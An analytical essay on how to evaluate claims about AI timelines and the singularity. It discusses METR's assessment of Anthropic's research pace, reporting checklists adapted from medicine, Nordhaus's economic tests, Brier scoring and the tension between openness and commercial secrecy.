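| Trend extended from autumn 2026 | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 50% success | About 40 hours | 3.6 months | Mid-2027 |
| OpenAI's own tasks, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
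| OpenAI's own tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes | 19 months | About 2041 |

The last date is the least reliable, because it extrapolates 14 years ahead from a rise of about three minutes over seven months. If the 80% horizon began to double every five months, as the 50% horizon has done, it would reach a working month in 2030. Even so, a forecaster whose prediction depends on agents that can do a month of research without supervision should probably expect them later than METR's tests suggest. A prediction that only requires AI to make human researchers much faster may not depend on reaching that threshold.

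METR's findings also affect dates through the pace of progress. Suppose that in October 2025 some milestone was ten years away at Anthropic's old pace. If the company now moves twice as fast and keeps doing so, it gets there in October 2030. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace would put the date anywhere from early 2029 to mid-2033. But if Anthropic was only catching up and returned to its old pace in October 2026, it would have made two years of progress in one and would reach the milestone eight years later, in October 2034. If AI keeps making AI research faster, the date could be well before 2030. METR's analysis of the bottlenecks would help most in choosing between these cases, but Anthropic redacted it.

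## What should a timeline claim show before it is credited?

Anthropic's redactions left outsiders with claims they couldn't fully check. Medicine has had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Researchers published at least 731 studies of models that predicted who had covid-19 or how it would develop in the first year of the pandemic alone. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, note that reviews of medical prediction studies have often found poor methods, missing details and overinterpreted results. They therefore drew up a checklist of 27 items that every such study should report. They chose the items by surveying specialists in two rounds, with 170 and 200 respondents, and then holding a meeting to settle the doubtful ones.

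Most of the checklist suits a forecast of the singularity, but it leaves gaps. A medical model makes predictions about many patients, so its errors can show up fairly soon, whereas a singularity could happen only once. The link between the measurement and the event is also much harder to justify than it is in medicine.

Work in other fields helps to fill these gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on AI benchmarks for construct validity, or how well a test measures what people take it to measure. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what effects this has had. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist Nordhaus (2021) devised several separate tests for runaway economic growth. Weather forecasting supplies a rule for scoring predictions.

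| Standard | Failure it prevents | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A defined event | The forecaster changes the meaning and declares success | Medical checklist: outcome, time horizon and how to assess them |
| An argued linking assumption | Skill at one task passes for general intelligence | Work on construct validity |
| Open data and filters | Nobody can find mistakes or convenient omissions | Medical checklist: data, code and reasons for omitting data |
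| Several curves | The date depends on a choice that readers never see | Medical checklist: type of model and reasons for it, extended here to rival models |
| Full uncertainty | A narrow range ignores doubts about the threshold or the curve | Medical checklist: confidence intervals, extended here to the baseline and the choice of model |
| A test on held-back years | A curve fits old data and fails on new data | Medical checklist: separate data for building and evaluating a model |
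| Agreement among measures with different flaws | One faulty metric decides the date | Chan and colleagues; Nordhaus |
| Disclosed interests | Readers miss a reason to check the claim | Medical checklist: funding and conflicts of interest |
| A dated prediction, later scored | People forget the failures and repeat the successes | Medical checklist: registration; scoring rules |

The nine standards mainly make errors easier to find, and a forecast can meet all of them and still be wrong. Collins and colleagues warn that their checklist covers reporting and should not be used to judge quality, since a researcher can report a bad method perfectly. Disclosing interests does especially little on its own, because people who learn of a conflict tend to correct for it badly.

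### From a score to an event

"AI will transform research by 2028" is hard to prove wrong, because almost any outcome would fit it. A forecaster could instead predict that by 31 December 2028, three outside researchers will find that one AI system completed at least eight of ten research projects without human help. The forecaster would also have to name the projects in advance. Researchers who follow the medical checklist give similar details. If an outcome requires judgement, they report who the judges are and whether anything kept them from knowing facts that could sway them.

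The linking assumption has two steps, from a test score to an ability and from the ability to the event. Construct validity concerns the first step. A high score on a test of "reasoning" is good evidence of reasoning only if the tasks require it. *Measuring what Matters* warns that weak links between tasks and abilities can misdirect research and policy, and it offers a checklist for benchmark designers that forecasters could also use to choose a benchmark.

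The second step needs a theory of how the ability would bring about the event. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers one for self-sustaining acceleration. It tentatively estimates that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The paper judges the actual effect to be smaller, but does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

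This condition is demanding. The ECI has recently risen about 14 points a year, so at 15% per point, research productivity would have to grow about sevenfold in a year (1.15^14 ≈ 7). If it only doubled, each point would have added about 5%. The 15% figure is very uncertain, partly because ECI points may not be equal in size. But critics can try to measure it, which makes it much more useful than a claim that better AI will obviously speed up AI research.

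### Rival curves and held-back years

Once the data and filters are public, anyone can fit another curve. Nordhaus put the data and code for his tests in a public archive, so a reader who distrusts his conclusion can rerun the tests. A forecaster should already have reported the date that each plausible curve gives.

The results may not have a meaningful average. Suppose a forecaster finds three curves equally plausible, and one reaches the threshold in 2027, one in 2031 and one never reaches it. The forecaster can still report a probability of one-third by the end of 2027 and two-thirds by the end of 2031, with the remaining third for never. If the threshold could also take either of two values, there are six cases to combine, and a range based on one curve and one threshold would be far too narrow.

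Holding back some years of data can help a forecaster choose between curves. Suppose a machine's errors per thousand words in eight successive years are 40, 34, 29, 25, 21, 18, 15.5 and 13. The forecaster holds back the last three years and fits a straight line to the first five. The line misses each of those five by less than one error, but it predicts 6.3 errors in the eighth year, less than half the true number. A curve that falls by a constant percentage, drawn through the first and fifth values, predicts 13.

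The test needs a detailed series. Translated's rounded averages are too coarse, because changing the 2017 value from 3 seconds to 3.05 changes which curve best predicts 2022. The test also works only if the forecaster hasn't already used the later years to choose the curve, since someone who has seen all eight values can easily pick a shape that passes. The most reliable version therefore tests the curve against measurements that haven't been made yet.

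Forecasters who expect growth to reach infinity could face a stricter test. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), the test concerns how the speed of improvement changes as capability rises. If *I* is capability and its yearly gain is proportional to *I*^*p*, growth is exponential when *p* is 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when *p* stays above 1. The proposed rule is to accept that *p* exceeds 1 only if

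*p̂* − *zs* > 1,

where *p̂* is the estimate of *p*, *s* is its standard error and *z* is about 1.645 for a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a claim of a singularity, no resource limit may hold growth back during the period either.

Suppose capability doubles from 100 to 200 while its yearly gain triples from 10 to 30. Then *p̂* is log 3/log 2, or about 1.58. With a standard error of 0.4, the left side is 1.58 − 0.66 = 0.92, so the evidence is too weak.

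This rule is strict about noise, but its result depends on where the scale starts. If the forecaster subtracts 50 from every score, capability rises from 50 to 150 and the gains stay the same, so *p̂* falls to exactly 1. Adding 100 instead raises it to about 2.7. The ECI has no natural zero, so a forecaster could get almost any answer by shifting the scale, and would have to justify the scale before running the test.

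### Measures that fail in different ways

Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric can track the automation of AI research, because each has weaknesses. Benchmarks leak into training data, and can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. Staff surveys record impressions, which may overstate a tool's usefulness while it is new and understate it once people take it for granted. Companies could also measure computing's share of their research spending, which should rise as machines replace researchers, but that share also depends on chip prices and salaries.

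Some measures can move in an unexpected direction. If AI takes over researchers' work, a company should eventually employ fewer of them. Before that, the company may hire more, because researchers may become more valuable for the parts of the work that AI can't do. A forecaster who used headcount alone could mistake the last stage before full automation for a lack of automation.

Measures that agree are more convincing if their errors are unrelated. Suppose three measures each have a 20% chance of showing an acceleration that isn't real. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.8% of the time. If all three rely on the same coding tests, that chance could be as high as 20%. Leaked test questions might explain a jump in benchmark scores, but they can't also explain software logs that show researchers moving from writing code to checking AI's work, or computing taking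 a larger share of spending.

The forecaster also has to choose the measures before seeing the results. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong benchmark results to help with marketing and recruitment, and warn that companies may omit weak results or report them selectively.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus applied this approach to the whole economy. In his model, businesses combine labour with information capital, meaning computers, software and similar equipment. If they can easily replace labour with this capital, the capital's share of the economy grows as it improves. Businesses can also use their output to produce more capital, which they can't do with workers, so growth keeps speeding up. In one simulation, where the number of workers stayed constant and capital improved by 10% a year, growth became explosive after about 70 years.

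The elasticity of substitution measures how easily workers can be replaced. In this model, an elasticity above 1 leads to runaway growth, while below 1 the shortage of workers eventually holds growth back. The simulation used 1.25. Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year and looked for six signs of it in American data, mostly up to 2014 or 2015.

The last column comes from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updated the tests on 1 July 2026.

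| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous; close to 1 | Dropped, because timely estimates are hard to make |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| A rising share of income going to capital | Positive, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Negative | Dropped, because the expected direction is unclear |
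| Information capital becoming a larger share of all capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Strong evidence on one measure, mild on two |
| Rapid productivity growth that official figures miss | Negative | Dropped for now, for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His two waiting times are the weakest part of the argument, because he got them by extending past trends until capital's share reaches 80%. For capital's share of income, he used a straight line that rises by about half a percentage point a year, but the share doesn't follow a straight line in his own model. The waiting times are therefore single-metric forecasts and, like others of that kind, depend on the choice of curve.

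The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now follows 12 indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. It explained in an earlier version that using several indicators would avoid too much sensitivity to any one. In July, two gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence".

Six of the 12 indicators earned at least a "mild" rating, which is weaker evidence than it looks. An indicator earns that rating if it is above 80% of the values the lab would expect had nothing changed since 2010. If the indicators were independent, chance alone would produce six or more such ratings only about 2% of the time, but three of the six concern computers and software, so they are not independent. Both strong ratings went to shares that were continuing a long upward trend. The lab deliberately counts that as evidence, but it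 doesn't show that recent AI has changed anything.

Productivity should be the clearest sign, but it needs interpretation. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that falling working hours account for much of the recent American gain. If output stays flat and hours fall 2%, output per hour rises about 2%. Hours could fall because AI replaces workers or because businesses cut jobs for other reasons. Either way, a runaway would require faster output growth, and in the Stanford data output growth was near its historical average.

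Optimists reply that the benefits of a new technology arrive only after a long period of investment. Fortune (2026) describes this as a J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises. The explanation is plausible, but its supporters can use it to excuse missing evidence indefinitely unless they say when the rise should begin.

There are also good reasons not to reject a timeline claim just because it fails Nordhaus's tests. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data and a growth model with strong assumptions. An intelligence explosion could also begin inside one company well before it affected national statistics. The tests are therefore useful against a claim like Stripe's, that the economy has already entered a singularity, but much less useful against a claim that recursive self-improvement will begin next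 year.

### Scoring two forecasters

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a scoring rule for forecasts in 1950. The forecaster gives an event a probability *p* between 0 and 1. The outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is (*p* − *o*)². A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all the events, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

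Imagine that two forecasters, Ana and Ben, predict five events for the coming year.

| Event | Happened? | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI scores 90% on a named coding test | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| An AI finishes a named month-long software project | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| An AI company halves its research staff | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
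| An AI-designed drug enters its final trials | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| An AI trains a better successor without human help | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.327 | | 0.212 |

Ana and Ben both thought that every event would probably happen, and both were right about three of the five, so a count of hits can't separate them. Ben has the better Brier score because he was less confident when he was wrong. Ana's score is worse than she would have got by always answering 50%. But five events are very few. If Ana's probabilities had all been correct, and the events unrelated, two or more of the events would have failed to happen about one time in 19, so this is only moderate evidence that she was overconfident.

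The rule also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the term (*p* − *q*)² depends on the announcement, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 30% and announces 60% should expect a score 0.09 worse. That may not deter a founder whose shares would rise on the announcement, but repeated exaggeration would leave a record that investors and journalists could look up.

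A timeline can be scored only if the forecaster gives probabilities. "AGI by 2029" includes none, while a median of 2030 with an 80% range from 2027 to 2045 normally gives three: 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2045. The 2045 forecast can't be scored in time to help anyone in 2026, so a long-range forecaster should also use the same theory to make predictions for the next year or two.

Old forecasts should be treated the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* checked Ray Kurzweil's expectation that technology would sharply raise economic growth. In the period it examined, American growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. Kurzweil's forecast was specific enough to check, which many later forecasts are not.

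### Three claims against nine standards

The next table applies the standards to Translated's 2022 forecast, the *AI 2027* model of April 2025 and METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated the pace of progress and did not forecast a date, but others have based dates on its estimate.

| Standard | Translated | *AI 2027* model | METR on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | Clear threshold, shifting meaning | Precise: a superhuman coder | Clear comparison with an earlier pace |
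| Argued link | Mostly asserted | Argued, partly from intuition | Argued, but mostly redacted |
| Open data and filters | Filters public, data private | Open enough for critics to rerun | Mostly private |
| Several curves | One straight line | Three shapes | Several statistical methods |
| Full uncertainty | No range | Wide range, guessed weights | 1.3 to 3 times; scale still in doubt |
| Held-back years | None reported | None before publication | None published |
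| Measures with different flaws | Error counts, added later | Second method by the same team | Test scores, interviews and company records |
| Disclosed interests | Products promoted beside the forecast | Lead author's past at OpenAI is public | Free access and credits disclosed |
| Dated and scored | Dated, never scored by the firm | Dated, graded by its own team | 12-month outlook, not yet due |

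One failure can matter more than several successes, so adding up the good cells would be a mistake. Even if Translated published every edit and fit ten curves, its date would apply only to translation unless it gave a better argument for the link to general intelligence.

The *AI 2027* model does best on openness, but this also made it look bad, because a critic was able to run its code and found the error in it. A forecast that nobody can rerun may contain a worse error that goes unnoticed. A list of corrections therefore doesn't prove that a forecast is less reliable than one without any.

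METR's assessment used the most varied evidence of the three but published the least of it. How much weight it deserves depends largely on how well private access can replace open data.

### Does openness help rivals?

A company can meet most of the nine standards without revealing secrets such as how it trains a model. It can define an event, give several curves, disclose its interests and submit to scoring. But a standard that forced companies to publish their best research methods could hasten the danger it was meant to reveal, and Anthropic defended its redactions on these grounds.

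The conflict is mostly about data, and some data is much more sensitive than the rest. Chan and colleagues rate benchmark results as low in sensitivity and a survey of how AI influences a company's major decisions as high. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some measures, such as how companies divide their computing power among activities. Governments could then publish industry totals, which would show the overall trend without exposing any one company's strategy.

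Naam thinks companies should go much further and compete to publish what the public needs to judge independently. He calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible, given its claim that AI will soon double its pace of progress. OpenAI's monthly success rates support his case, because they show how often agents complete research tasks but don't give competitors a method to copy. Anthropic could probably release similar figures with little harm to itself. It would be harder to publish its reasons for thinking that a particular bottleneck will not slow its research.

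A company could give an auditor a sealed copy of a forecast that is too sensitive to publish, stating the event, the probability and the date. The auditor would open it on that date. This would stop the company from dropping failed forecasts without mention, though it would not help readers decide what to believe now.

### How far can an evaluator replace published data?

An independent evaluator with real access can settle some questions almost as well as publication would. It can confirm that the scores are genuine, that the company hasn't left out the bad ones and that the redactions don't conceal strong evidence against the conclusion. To do this, it must be able to choose which records to examine and say publicly which conclusions depend on hidden material. METR had much of this freedom at Anthropic.

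Access is a poorer substitute when the evidence needs interpretation, as METR's did. A second evaluation team, working separately, would help considerably. If each team has a 70% chance of noticing a serious mistake and their blind spots are unrelated, at least one will notice it 91% of the time. The gain will be smaller if both teams come from the same small circle of researchers.

Open data lets anyone check a claim, including people the company would not have thought to appoint. Nobody hired titotal to examine the *AI 2027* model, for example. Even two excellent evaluators could miss an error in the code that an outsider would recognize. Giving evaluators private access should therefore earn a claim considerably more trust than the company's word alone, but somewhat less than publishing the data would.

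### How high should the bar be?

The nine standards apply to forecasts, so they need not silence people who have something urgent to report. An engineer who notices that AI agents have begun to improve their own training code may have no data series or fitted curve, and no time to produce them. The engineer can still report the observation, because it is a claim about the present and colleagues can check the code. The standards apply only if somebody adds that the singularity will therefore arrive in 2028.

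The standards also favour organisations with staff and data. A large company can fill in a checklist more easily than a lone critic, even if the critic is right. Readers should therefore use the standards to decide how much a claim ought to change their minds, not as a pass-or-fail test.

People will keep using informal forecasts to make decisions. A student choosing a degree in 2026 can't wait for a model that meets all nine standards, and a student who ignores every forecast is in effect forecasting that little will change. A company's assurance that AGI is decades away is also a forecast and deserves the same scrutiny. Even an informal forecaster can state an event, a date and a probability in one sentence.

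How much evidence a timeline claim needs depends on what it would cost to act on it. A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* is worth taking when the probability of that loss exceeds *C*/*L*. Suppose an agency fears that AI could disable a regional power grid by 2028 and cause $1 billion of damage. A $10 million backup system that would prevent the damage is worth buying if the probability is above 1%, while a $400 million rebuilding programme with the same effect requires a probability above 40%.

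A claim that meets only two or three of the standards might reasonably raise the agency's estimate from 0.5% to 3%. That is enough to justify the backup system but far from enough to justify the rebuilding programme. Before spending $400 million, the agency should ask for the data, rival curves and a second opinion, unless waiting would be dangerous.

The formula leaves out the value of being able to reverse a decision. An agency can cancel a software contract after a year, but it can't easily reopen a power station that it has demolished, so it should demand stronger evidence before taking a step it can't undo. A decision not to act can also be irreversible. If a government waits for perfect evidence of recursive self-improvement and the claim turns out to be true, it may be too late to regulate. The best response to a weak but serious claim of this kind is often a cheap measure that keeps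 options open, such as requiring companies to report their research speed confidentially every month.
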